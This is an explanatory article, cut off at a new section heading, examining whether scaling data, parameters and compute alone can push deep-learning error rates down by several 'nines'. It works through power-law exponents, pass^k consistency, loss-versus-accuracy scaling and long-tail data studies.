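# Can scaling deep learning alone make AI reliable? Data costs, error rates and the evidence

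## What does it mean for scaling alone to close a reliability gap?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers train neural networks on large numbers of examples instead of writing out the rules of a task by hand. Chatbots, machine translation, speech recognition and the vision systems of self-driving cars all use it. The error rates of these systems fall fairly predictably when developers give them more examples, enlarge the networks and spend more computation on training, which developers call scaling. But each further improvement takes more resources than the last. A system that gets nine answers in ten right is good enough for some purposes and useless or dangerous for others, so it matters whether scaling alone can raise that to 999 in 1,000 or beyond, or whether developers will have to add something else.

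### How training works

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called parameters. The largest networks have trillions of them. The parameters start random. The training procedure feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the right one, calculates a penalty for the difference, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty. It then repeats this with the next example, many millions of times. The average penalty is called the training loss. Researchers usually also track the penalty on examples held back from training, since a network can memorise the ones it trains on.

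A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, trains on stretches of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It assigns a probability to every candidate, and the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so the loss is lower when the model gives real text a higher probability. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, which grows with the number of parameters and the amount of data.

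This first stage is called pre-training. Most developers now add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

### Error rates and nines

The error rate is the share of attempts on a defined set of tasks that fail, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. Engineers count high accuracies in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine is a tenfold cut in errors. Over a million queries, 99.9% accuracy means 1,000 failures, while 99.999%, or five nines, means 10. A test of 500 tasks is too small to show that a system has reached five nines. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that ordinary random testing needs about ten million trials to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million.

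The number of nines a use needs depends on the cost of a failure. Suppose an automated reply saves a business $5 each time and a wrong reply costs $50 to fix. The business breaks even at one error in ten. If a wrong reply costs $50,000, it breaks even at one error in 10,000, which means four nines of reliability.

Real applications also differ in how reliable they need to be. A programmer reads a coding assistant's suggestion before using it, so a bad one wastes a few minutes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that a system that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant and still be unacceptable working on its own. The paper also describes how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. No employee checked the answer before it reached him,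 and a tribunal in British Columbia made the airline pay damages. Aviation has one of the strictest requirements, with a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. That target counts hours rather than tasks, so it does not convert neatly into an error rate for a chatbot, but it gives an idea of how widely requirements differ.

### Capability and reliability

A system is capable of a task if it can do it at least sometimes, and reliable if it does it correctly every time, across repeated runs and small changes such as a rewording of the request. Classical engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that this definition is a poor fit for AI agents (language models that act through software tools), because nobody has listed the web pages, tools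 and instructions an agent will meet. An agent's error rate therefore applies to the set of tasks it was measured on, and may not carry over to another.

Three measures separate capability from reliability. Pass@1 is the success rate on a single attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k because an agent has to get the same request right for every customer who makes it. Suppose two agents attempt each of ten tasks five times. Agent A always solves the same six tasks and always fails the other four. Agent B has a 60% chance of success on every attempt at every task.

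| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B | 60% | 99% | 8% |

Agent B's figures come from two formulas in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026): with a success rate R, pass^k is R^k and pass@k is 1 − (1 − R)^k. These hold only if attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. When some tasks are harder than others, pass^k is higher than R^k. Real systems fall somewhere between A and B. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran business tasks twenty times each. Claude Opus 5 scored 66.5% on pass@1 and 47.5% on pass^20, where agent B's formula would have predicted 0.03%. Pass@1 alone can't be used to distinguish A from B, but much published work reports only that figure, too often from a single run, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026).

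People use "reliability gap" to mean two things. One is the difference between a system's success rate and the rate a use requires. If a use requires 99%, agents A and B are both 39 points short. The other is the difference between what a system can do once and what it does every time. Only agent B has this second gap, because it can solve nearly every task but not consistently. Scaling might give agent A the new abilities it needs without making agent B more consistent, or the reverse.

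Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway, so the distinction between capability and reliability doesn't matter. They agree that this holds at 100% accuracy, since a model that always succeeds is trivially consistent, but reply that current models are far from that level. That seems right, though it leaves open whether reliability improves with capability before that point. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that some larger language models start an answer with fewer factual errors but deteriorate more as the answer goes on, which is at least a reason not to assume that both improve together.

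### The power law

The usual description of how error falls with data is a power law plus a constant:

error = a × D^(−β) + irreducible error

D is the amount of training data, counted in examples or pieces of text. The constant a sets the overall level of the curve and depends on the task and the network's design. The scaling exponent β sets how steeply the error falls as D grows. Irreducible error is the error that remains no matter how large D becomes. Researchers fit curves of the same form with parameters or compute in place of data, each with its own exponent.

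If a = 1, β = 0.25 and the irreducible error is 1%, then with 10,000 examples the reducible error is 10% and the total is 11%. With 100 million examples, the reducible error is 1% and the total is 2%. With a trillion, the reducible error is 0.1% and the total is 1.1%. Each tenfold cut in the reducible error took 10,000 times as much data, and the last one lowered the total by only 0.9 percentage points. In general, a tenfold cut requires 10^(1/β) times as much data, which is 100 times as much at β = 0.5 and 10 billion times as much at β = 0.1.

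Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, tested this form at the Chinese company Baidu on translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They describe a learning curve with three regions. With very little data, a network does no better than guessing. With more data, error follows the power law over a long range, then levels off at an irreducible floor, which they reached only in toy problems and never in a real application. Their exponents lay between about 0.07 and 0.35, well below the 0.5 or 1 that theory predicted. Better network designs lowered a but left β unchanged. Lowering a reduces error by a constant factor, but only a higher β would reduce how many times more data each further nine requires.

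The floor comes partly from wrong labels in the data and partly from inputs that don't determine the answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) analyzes the second source. It defines a task's reliability ceiling as the fraction of the uncertainty about the right output that the input removes, and proves that no model of any size can exceed it. The ceiling is 1 for a formal proof or a program with a complete specification. For a medical diagnosis, it is below 1 until someone orders more tests. For creative writing, it is always below 1, because what makes an output right is partly a matter of taste. Tasks where people demand 99.99% or 99.999% reliability usually have a correct answer, so missing information is probably a bigger problem in practice than matters of taste. That information has to come from something other than a bigger model, such as looking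 up a document or asking the user a question.

### What counts as scaling alone

In the narrow sense, scaling alone means using the same training recipe with more data, parameters and training compute. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had this sense in mind when he called pre-training "a particular scaling recipe" in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, his conversation with Dwarkesh Patel. He expects pre-training to run out of data and doubts that a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

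The broad sense adds more reinforcement learning and more test-time compute, which is the computation a model uses while answering, for instance to reason for longer. It still excludes new methods and outside checks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defends something close to it. What he calls the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he wrote down in 2017 and repeated to Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential*, is that clever techniques matter little compared with a short list of things such as raw compute, the quantity and breadth of data, the length of training, and a training objective that can keep growing. He says that scores on many reinforcement-learning tasks rise log-linearly with training, so multiplying the training by a given factor adds about the same number of points each time, and steady gains require exponentially more training. Even his list goes beyond the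 narrow sense, since somebody has to choose broad data and a good objective.

Sutskever and Amodei describe the same shift from pre-training to reinforcement learning. Amodei counts it as more scaling, but Sutskever says "I wouldn't even call it scaling" and finds the boundary "a little bit ambiguous" once people invent new ways of training. Some of the disagreement over whether scaling works is only about what "scaling" means.

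Tools such as search engines and calculators fall outside both senses of scaling, as do new learning algorithms, human reviewers and verifiers. A verifier is a procedure outside the model that checks whether an output is correct. Consider a model that writes programs. Training a larger version on more code is scaling in the narrow sense. Giving it more practice on programming problems, and ten minutes to reason before it answers, is scaling in the broad sense. If a test suite then rejects every program that fails, the customer sees fewer faulty programs, but the model's own error rate is unchanged. The distinction is slightly less clear in training, because reinforcement learning needs a grader, and for code that grader is often a test suite. A sensible rule is that scaling alone can include a grader during training, but not an outside check on the answers the model gives afterwards.

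### The pessimistic argument

*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), which compares general models with specialised ones, separates three claims that are easy to run together: that scaling improves performance, that the improvement is less than proportional, and that scaling closes the gap to a given target. A pessimist can accept the improvement in full and still deny that it closes the gap. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, make the case in its bluntest form, taking β = 0.1 as a generous estimate and concluding that the tenfold cut in error is out of reach. Spelled out, with the reply open to a defender of scaling after each step, the argument runs:

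1. Error falls as a power law in training data. (Reply: the best-known curves describe loss, and error on real tasks may fall faster.)
2. The exponent is small, so each nine multiplies the data required by an enormous factor. (Reply: the exponent differs between tasks, and better-chosen data might raise it.)
3. Important uses demand several nines. (Reply: many valuable uses do not, because failures are cheap or a person checks the work.)
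4. Data and compute are finite. (Reply: the limits may be far off, and reinforcement learning makes new training material.)
5. So scaling alone will not reach the reliability those uses demand. (Reply: perhaps so in the narrow sense, but not in the broad one.)

The conclusion depends on the numbers in the second, third and fourth steps. Across the range that Hestness and colleagues measured, adding one nine of reliability requires between about 700 and about 200 trillion times more data, ignoring any floor on the error rate. Getting 700 times more data would be a large engineering project, but the upper figure is out of reach.

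The weakest step is probably the first, where Coveney and Succi treat loss as if it were error, which they admit is "not entirely correct". A small change in loss can go with a large change in error. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.49 and a wrong one 0.51, and always outputs the likelier, so that it fails every time. Shifting 0.02 of probability to the right answer would make it succeed every time, but would lower the loss on that answer only from 0.71 to 0.67. The scaling exponent also depends on the measure used. In the image experiments by Hestness and colleagues, it was 0.31 when only the network's first guess counted and 0.49 when any of its top five guesses did.

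Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of scaling, has made a related objection since 2022, including in Fortune (2025), that the measures that improved with scale are not the ones that matter. He directs this at optimists who infer reliability from a falling loss curve, but it applies equally to pessimists who infer unreliability from a slowly falling one. Coveney and Succi also leave out reasoning models, which rely on reinforcement learning and longer computation per answer, so their argument as it stands applies only to scaling in the narrow sense.

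## How much more data does a lower error rate cost?

The pessimistic argument depends on the value of the scaling exponent β, which researchers have been measuring since 2017. The values differ widely between tasks, and some of the best-known ones describe a language model's loss rather than its error rate, so they shouldn't all be used in the same calculation.

### Measuring the exponent

For each of their four applications, Hestness and colleagues took a standard dataset, shuffled it and drew training sets from it, each about twice as large as the last, until the largest was 100 to 1,000 times the smallest. For every training set they searched for the network that did best on a fixed batch of held-out examples. Then they plotted the error of these best networks against the amount of data. The work used about 50 years of processor time and gave these slopes:

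| Task | What counts as error | β |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | loss per word | 0.066 |
| Predicting the next character | loss per character | 0.094 |
| Translating German to English | share of word pieces wrong | 0.128 |
| Recognising speech | share of characters wrong | 0.299 |
| Classifying images | share of first guesses wrong | 0.309 |

The 0.35 at the top of their published range is a loss exponent for images, so it isn't a rate of mistakes either.

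In the translation experiments, the exponent depended on whether the network grew with the data. With a network of fixed size, the error fell with an exponent of 0.30 or 0.36, depending on the size, and then levelled off because the network had run out of capacity. When the researchers enlarged the network as they added data, the straight stretch of the curve became longer, but its exponent dropped to 0.128, which means the error fell more slowly. Developers normally enlarge their networks as they collect data, so 0.128 is the more useful figure.

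On the largest training sets, the measured errors tended to drift above the power-law line. Hestness and colleagues attributed this to large networks being harder to tune, and when they tuned the word models more, the errors fell back to the line or just above it. The power law therefore describes the error a developer gets after extensive tuning, and a less carefully tuned model will have a higher error.

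### The price of one nine

Without irreducible error, each additional nine requires 10^(1/β) times as much data. The error with D examples is then a × D^(−β). If a developer needs D′ examples to cut the error to a tenth, dividing the old error by the new one gives (D′/D)^β = 10, so D′/D = 10^(1/β).

The multiple doesn't depend on the constant a, so a network design that only lowers a doesn't change it. It doesn't depend on the starting error either, so moving from 99% to 99.9% accuracy takes the same multiple as moving from 90% to 99%, applied to the data the developer has already used. At β = 0.35, adding one nine takes about 720 times the data, adding two takes about 520,000 times, and adding three takes about 370 million times.

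Irreducible error further increases the data needed. If error can't fall below E, reducing it from e₁ to e₂ takes ((e₁ − E)/(e₂ − E))^(1/β) times as much data. The table gives this multiple for going from 90% to 99% accuracy.

| β | No floor | Floor of 0.5% | Floor of 0.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 361 | about 8,300 |
| 0.35 | about 720 | about 4,500 | about 400,000 |
| 0.2 | 100,000 | about 2.5 million | about 6 billion |
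| 0.07 | about 2 × 10^14 | about 2 × 10^18 | about 10^28 |

With a floor of 0.5%, cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% means shrinking the reducible part from 9.5% to 0.5%, a nineteenfold reduction instead of a tenfold one. With a floor of 1%, no amount of data is enough. With a floor of 0.1%, reaching 99% accuracy takes only slightly more data than it would with no floor, but 99.9% is out of reach.

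Some error floors come from mistakes in the test. If 1% of the answer key is wrong, a system that is always right will score 99%, and a developer could spend a lot of money on data trying to remove errors that the system isn't making.

Training on more data also takes more compute, which grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of examples. If a developer enlarges the network in proportion to the data, compute grows with the square of the increase. At β = 0.35, adding one nine would take about 520,000 times the compute. Hestness and colleagues found that their best image networks grew more slowly, with roughly the 0.57 power of the data, which lowers the figure to about 31,000.

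### The projections of 2019 and 2020

In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, three of the Baidu researchers (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) used the curves to forecast how much data each task would need to reach the accuracy experts wanted, drawing on earlier estimates of the irreducible error. Cutting the character error in speech recognition from 9.5% to 4% would take 33 times the data. Cutting the image error from 19.4% to 5% would take 81 times, and cutting the translation error from 28% to 12% would take 750 times. Word language models would need 100 times the data to reach their target, and character language models would need 971 times.

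The most ambitious of these targets is a 3.9-fold reduction in error, less than the tenfold reduction needed for another nine of reliability. With the same exponents, a tenfold reduction would take about 1,700 times the data for images, 2,700 times for speech and 65 million times for translation.

They also calculated that one pass through the enlarged dataset on a single chip would take about three months for images or speech, 84 years for the word model and 9,600 years for the character model. In a case study, they estimated that a network design needing less computation, with the work spread over 2,048 chips, would cut the word model's time to about a week per pass.

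Developers went well past these sizes. The 2019 projection called for a word model with 23.8 billion parameters, trained on 77 billion words, and a character model with 146 billion parameters. Within three years, OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses several models, including Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was trained on 50 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), counting repeats. That is around 650 times the text projected for the word model. So a data requirement that looks absurd to one generation of engineers may be routine for the next, at least when it means hundreds of times more data. But this growth doesn't test the 2019 curves, because the later models use a different network design and different text.

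Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, made a gloomier forecast, for compute instead of data. In theory, the typical error of a statistical estimate falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes at least four times the data. They assumed that the network has to grow in proportion to the data, which makes compute grow as the square of the data. Cutting the error by some factor therefore multiplies the compute by at least the fourth power of that factor. Adding a nine, which means cutting the error tenfold, would take at least 10,000 times the compute.

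This bound is less firm for error rates, because the square-root rule describes the size of numerical errors, and Thompson and colleagues apply it to right-or-wrong answers by analogy. Some of the theory that Hestness and colleagues review predicts that the error rate is inversely proportional to the amount of data (β = 1). In that case, cutting the error rate tenfold would take only 100 times the compute.

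The measured compute requirements were much higher than the bound, though. Thompson and colleagues reviewed 1,058 papers and compared the reported results with the compute used. On ImageNet, a test in which a network sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, compute grew as about the ninth power of performance, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 13.9. At the ninth power, cutting the error rate tenfold takes a billion times the compute. When they estimated compute from the hardware each team had used, the exponent was about 14 for ImageNet and around 50 for object detection, translation and picking out names in text.

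Their cost projections match the steeper ImageNet estimate. Cutting the error rate from 11.5%, the best at the time, to 5% would take 100,000 times the compute and cost about $100 billion. Cutting it to 1% would cost about 10^20 dollars, far more than the output of the world economy.

These exponents are an unreliable measure of how much scaling a lower error rate requires. Hestness and colleagues varied the data and re-tuned the network each time, but Thompson and colleagues compared systems that different teams had built in different years with different methods. Compute explained only 43% of the variation in the ImageNet results. If two teams used very different amounts of compute and got similar results, the fitted exponent goes up, even if one team simply used its compute inefficiently. An exponent of 50 for object detection probably reflects such differences between teams more than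 it reflects object detection itself.

Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay these sums, and meant them to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become. They projected that reaching a 5% error rate on ImageNet would take 10^28 arithmetic operations. MAI-Base-2 uses 80 billion of its parameters on each token, so by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, some 400 times fewer. Thompson and colleagues estimate that three years of algorithmic progress is equivalent to only a tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, closing a 100,000-fold gap through algorithms alone would take fifteen years.

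### Is the cost exponential?

Under a power law, the data required to reach a given error rate is D = (a/error)^(1/β), which is a polynomial in one divided by the error. Halving the error always multiplies the data by 2^(1/β), or about seven at β = 0.35. People often say that the data required grows exponentially as errors fall, which is true only if they count reliability in nines. Since k nines correspond to an error rate of 10^(−k), the data required is proportional to 10^(k/β), which is exponential in k.

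The data needed would grow much faster if it were exponential in 1/error. Suppose the data doubled each time 1/error went up by one. Going from a 10% error to a 1% error raises 1/error from 10 to 100, which would take 90 doublings, or about 10^27 times the data. Going from 1% to 0.1% would take another 900 doublings. Thompson and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind as well as their power law, and both fit the published results about equally well. For a 1% error on ImageNet, the power law implies 10^14 times the compute of 2020, and the exponential curve implies 10^106 times.

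The resources needed grow exponentially with the number of nines, but the resources available can grow exponentially too. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used by leading systems rose about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2019. At that pace, accuracy on ImageNet would gain one nine every nine years, even though the compute needed there rises with the ninth power of the improvement. The pace is hard to sustain because most of the growth came from running more chips for longer, and the supply of data is also limited.

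### Why a language model's loss is not an error rate

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published the most famous scaling exponents in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained Transformers, the network design behind today's language models, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

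They also concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces very large models such as GPT-3 to this advice. The advice turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and found that model size and text should grow at the same rate, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as their earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher across a wide range of tests, and better than Megatron-Turing NLG, which had more than seven times as many parameters.

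Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the loss as a sum of three terms:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. As *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains, the second term comes from approximating language with a network of limited size and the third from training on a limited sample. The first term, E, is the loss that a perfect model of language would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. Hundreds of names could follow the words "my sister's name is", so even a model that gives each of them exactly the right probability has some loss whichever one comes next. Kaplan and colleagues used formulas without such a term, in which the loss could fall to zero, though they wrote that the trend had to flatten out at some point.

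The law for MAI-Base-2 and its smaller relatives, which Bu and colleagues reproduce from Microsoft, shows how large E can be:

loss = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C/10^22)^(−0.177)

C is training compute. For the full model, which used 2.4 × 10^25 operations, the formula gives a loss of about 0.80, of which 0.70 is the floor. Cutting the remaining loss of roughly 0.10 by nine-tenths would take about 450,000 times as much compute and lower the total loss to 0.71.

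Most of the floor comes from choices that are not mistakes, such as which of several good words a writer used, so it doesn't mean the error rate is stuck at 70% or 80%. Majumdar makes the same point about programs. Many different pieces of code satisfy one specification, with different variable names or a different order of steps, so a model that can't predict the exact text of a program can still write one that passes every test. The error rate on the task therefore doesn't need to have a floor above zero, even though the loss on the text does.

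So the small exponents for language can't be used directly in the table of nines. If 0.05 and 0.1 were error exponents, each nine would take 10^20 or 10^10 times the resources. But those figures are for a tenfold cut in total loss, which is impossible for any model and which no one needs. This rules out the most extreme version of the pessimistic argument, but it doesn't show that each nine takes few extra resources. The small reducible part of the loss could contain a great many mistakes that matter, and we can't tell how many from the loss alone.

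### From loss to task accuracy

To estimate how much more data a lower error rate requires, researchers have to connect loss or compute to the share of tasks a model gets right. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a common two-step method, following a procedure that Meta used for its Llama 3 models. It first predicts the loss on a task's text from the model's size and data, then converts that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. While the loss is high, the model is guessing, so the curve starts out flat. As the loss falls, small improvements make the right answer the most likely one on many questions at once, and accuracy rises quickly. The curve flattens again when only the hard questions remain.

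How well loss predicts performance on a task depends a lot on how the loss is calculated. An average over all tokens gives a comma as much weight as the digit that decides a sum. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) gives more weight to the tokens that matter for a given ability. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, predictions from the plain average missed by about 27 percentage points on a typical model, while predictions from the weighted loss missed by about 8. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the sensible ending to a short passage, the plain average did slightly better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that one average loss can't carry enough information to predict every task and that a single S-curve is too rigid. It replaces the curve with a small neural network trained to make the predictions.

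In *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measure how often the correct next token is among a model's top guesses, and find that this also improves predictably with model size. This measure is closer to an error rate than loss is, because a model that always outputs its most likely token is right exactly when the correct token ranks first. However, it still covers only single tokens, not whole tasks.

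Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss. At Apple they trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and tested them on twelve benchmarks. If Q is accuracy, adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, and C is training compute, their law is:

−log Q = A/C^α

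This gives an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. They fitted the curve to smaller models and used it to predict the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times the compute, missing by about 2 percentage points on average. The error was largest on GSM8K, at 5.6 points.

The formula has a consequence for reliability that is easy to miss. When Q is close to 1, −log Q is almost exactly 1 − Q, the error rate. (For Q = 0.99 it is 0.01005.) So at the top of the S-curve the error rate is a plain power law in compute, and each nine costs 10^(1/α) times the compute. Taking α = 0.3 purely as an illustration, the stages cost:

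| Change in accuracy | Points gained | Compute multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 40 | about 55 |
| 50% to 90% | 40 | about 530 |
| 90% to 99% | 9 | about 2,500 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 0.9 | about 2,200 |

The middle of an S-curve looks like a straight line when the horizontal axis is the logarithm of compute, which fits Amodei's remark that many scores rise by about the same number of points each time training is multiplied by a given factor. After a model goes from 10% to 90% on a benchmark, the last ten points come more slowly. A logistic curve, the other common S-shape, also turns into a power law near the top, so the slowdown doesn't depend on the formula Krajewski and colleagues chose.

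This result depends on accuracy being able to reach 100%, as the main law assumes. An appendix gives a version with a lower ceiling for benchmarks with mislabelled or ambiguous questions. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), which gives models hints of varying strength so that small models score above zero, also fits an S-curve whose ceiling can be below 100%. If the ceiling is 98%, accuracy can never reach 99%.

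A fitted ceiling on accuracy may still be lower than the true one. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), the fitted irreducible error shrank as models had more attempts at each problem, and reached zero at around 300 attempts. So at least some of the irreducible error fitted for a single attempt comes from inconsistency on problems that the models have the information and ability to solve, rather than from a limit set by the task.

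### A recent case: safety probes

Good measurements of how error changes with scale are still uncommon outside language-model loss. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) is one of the most careful. It studies small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to detect, for example, harmful requests. Wu and Wei built six datasets with up to a million labelled examples each and trained probes on 20 models with up to 72 billion parameters.

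Their error measure is 1 − AUROC, the chance that the probe gets the order wrong when it scores one example of each kind, such as a false statement and a true one. This is an error rate rather than a loss, but it only counts ranking mistakes. The share of messages that a probe would wrongly flag or pass also depends on where the operator sets the threshold.

In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the error in judging whether statements are true fell from 0.18 for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.056 for the largest (72 billion). Across the seven models, the error stayed close to a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.22, so each doubling of the model removed about 14% of the remaining error. At that rate, adding a nine of reliability, which means cutting the error tenfold, takes about 35,000 times the parameters. Starting from the 72-billion-parameter model, that would require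 about 2.5 quadrillion parameters, roughly 900 times the size of MAI-Base-2.

Other families of models had different slopes. Each doubling of parameters multiplied the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 in Ministral-3. At those rates, gaining a nine takes about 340 times the parameters in Qwen3.5 and between three and four billion times in Ministral-3. Something in how developers built or trained these families changed the exponent, which is more encouraging than the 2017 finding that better designs only lower a. Wu and Wei don't identify what it was, and they had only four sizes of Qwen3.5 and three of Ministral-3 to fit.

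Adding labels had a different effect from enlarging the model. The error fell quickly towards a floor that depended on the model's size, and stopped there. The smallest Qwen2.5 model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its floor, and the largest needed about 240. Once the error is near its floor, a safety team gains almost nothing by collecting more labels, but changing the model may still reduce it.

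### How far the curves can be trusted

Adding a nine, which means cutting the error rate tenfold, is far outside the range of most of these measurements. Even at β = 0.35 it takes 720 times the data, while Krajewski and colleagues tested their law on a 6.7-fold increase in compute, and Wu and Wei predicted only the next model size up. In the work on generative evaluations, the fits of pass rates became stable only when they included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. Loss is easier to predict over a wide range. Bu and colleagues forecast the final loss of MAI-Base-2 to within 0.3%, using Microsoft's law, the training curves of models with at most about a 130th of its compute, and three early readings from the large model itself. That is impressive, but a forecast of loss doesn't give the error rate on any particular task.

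The forecasts of accuracy are also too coarse for this purpose. An average miss of 2 percentage points is fine for planning a model that will score around 70%, but it is more than twice the 0.9-point difference between 99% and 99.9%. Wu and Wei's laws came within 0.02 of the true error in 72% of cases, but 0.02 is more than a third of the error of their best Qwen2.5 probe on true and false statements.

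Many tasks don't follow a neat curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed existing data and found that task performance followed a clear linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. Krajewski and colleagues got much better results with a different formula and a controlled set of models, so the methods probably cause some of the irregularity. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports another explanation from earlier work, that scoring only a model's top choice weakens the link between its probabilities and its score.

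Even the standard scaling laws are not fully settled. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which tried to replicate Hoffmann and colleagues' fit from a partial reconstruction of their data, disputes their fitted constants and confidence intervals. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) point out that exponents can change with how a network learns and how its developers prepare the data, and that the power-law form could itself be an artefact of overly restrictive fits. Small errors in the exponent β greatly change the estimate of how much data is needed. If the true exponent is 0.25 but a researcher measures 0.2, they will estimate that each extra nine needs 100,000 times as much data, when it really needs 10,000 times as much. Over three nines, their estimate will be 1,000 times too high.

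## Why do rare cases need so much more data?

Researchers have two main explanations for small scaling exponents. One is that rare cases together make up a large share of a system's inputs, and a developer has to collect a lot of data before most of them appear. The other is that inputs vary in so many ways at once that a new one is usually far from any training example. The rare-case explanation has had more direct testing, mostly on models that link images with text.

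### Accuracy and the number of examples

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns from captioned pictures to match images with text. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with phrases such as "a photo of a goldfish" and picks the closest match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because nobody trains the model on the classification task. Many took its success as a sign that CLIP could handle new concepts. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues checked whether the concepts were really new in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024).

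They took 4,029 concepts, mostly names of objects, from 27 test datasets and counted how often each occurred in five training sets of 3 million to 400 million captioned images. A training example counted only if a text search found the concept in the caption and an image-tagging program found it in the picture. They compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 models that generate images from text.

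CLIP's accuracy on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples of it, so each tenfold increase in examples went with the same gain in percentage points. The image generators' quality scores followed the same pattern.

Udandarao and colleagues tested whether frequent concepts only look easier because the training data contain near-copies of the test images. They removed the 50 million examples most similar to the test images from a training set of 200 million. Accuracy fell substantially, but the straight line remained. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million synthetic image-caption pairs with a different mix of concepts.

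More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in the training sets. The same ones tended to be rare in each set, so switching to another crawl of the web isn't enough to fill the gaps. Udandarao and colleagues picked 290 of the rarest, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, and built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 130,000 images of them. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. But the gap narrowed among the larger models, where each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

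The straight line is little help in estimating how much data high reliability takes. Suppose accuracy rises 10 points with each tenfold increase in examples. Going from 50% to 90% then takes 10,000 times as many examples, but going from 90% to 99% takes only eight times as many, and with slightly more the line would pass 100%. It has to bend before that, as the S-curves for benchmark scores do, and the study didn't measure how the remaining error shrinks above the bend.

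The study also compares different concepts within a model rather than measuring the effect of adding examples of one concept. Some rare concepts may be intrinsically harder to recognize. A tropical kingbird, for example, looks like several other birds and would probably be hard to identify even if it were common.

There is less evidence on newer systems because developers rarely publish their training data. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) instead used the frequency of emotion words in Google Books. It reports that this frequency correlates with how well Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL recognise each emotion, in both English and Chinese. This is only partial support, because word counts in books are a weak proxy for training data. For language models, *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reviews earlier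 experiments in which models recalled rare facts much less well than common ones, and the gap was still significant in larger models.

### How a long tail produces a small exponent

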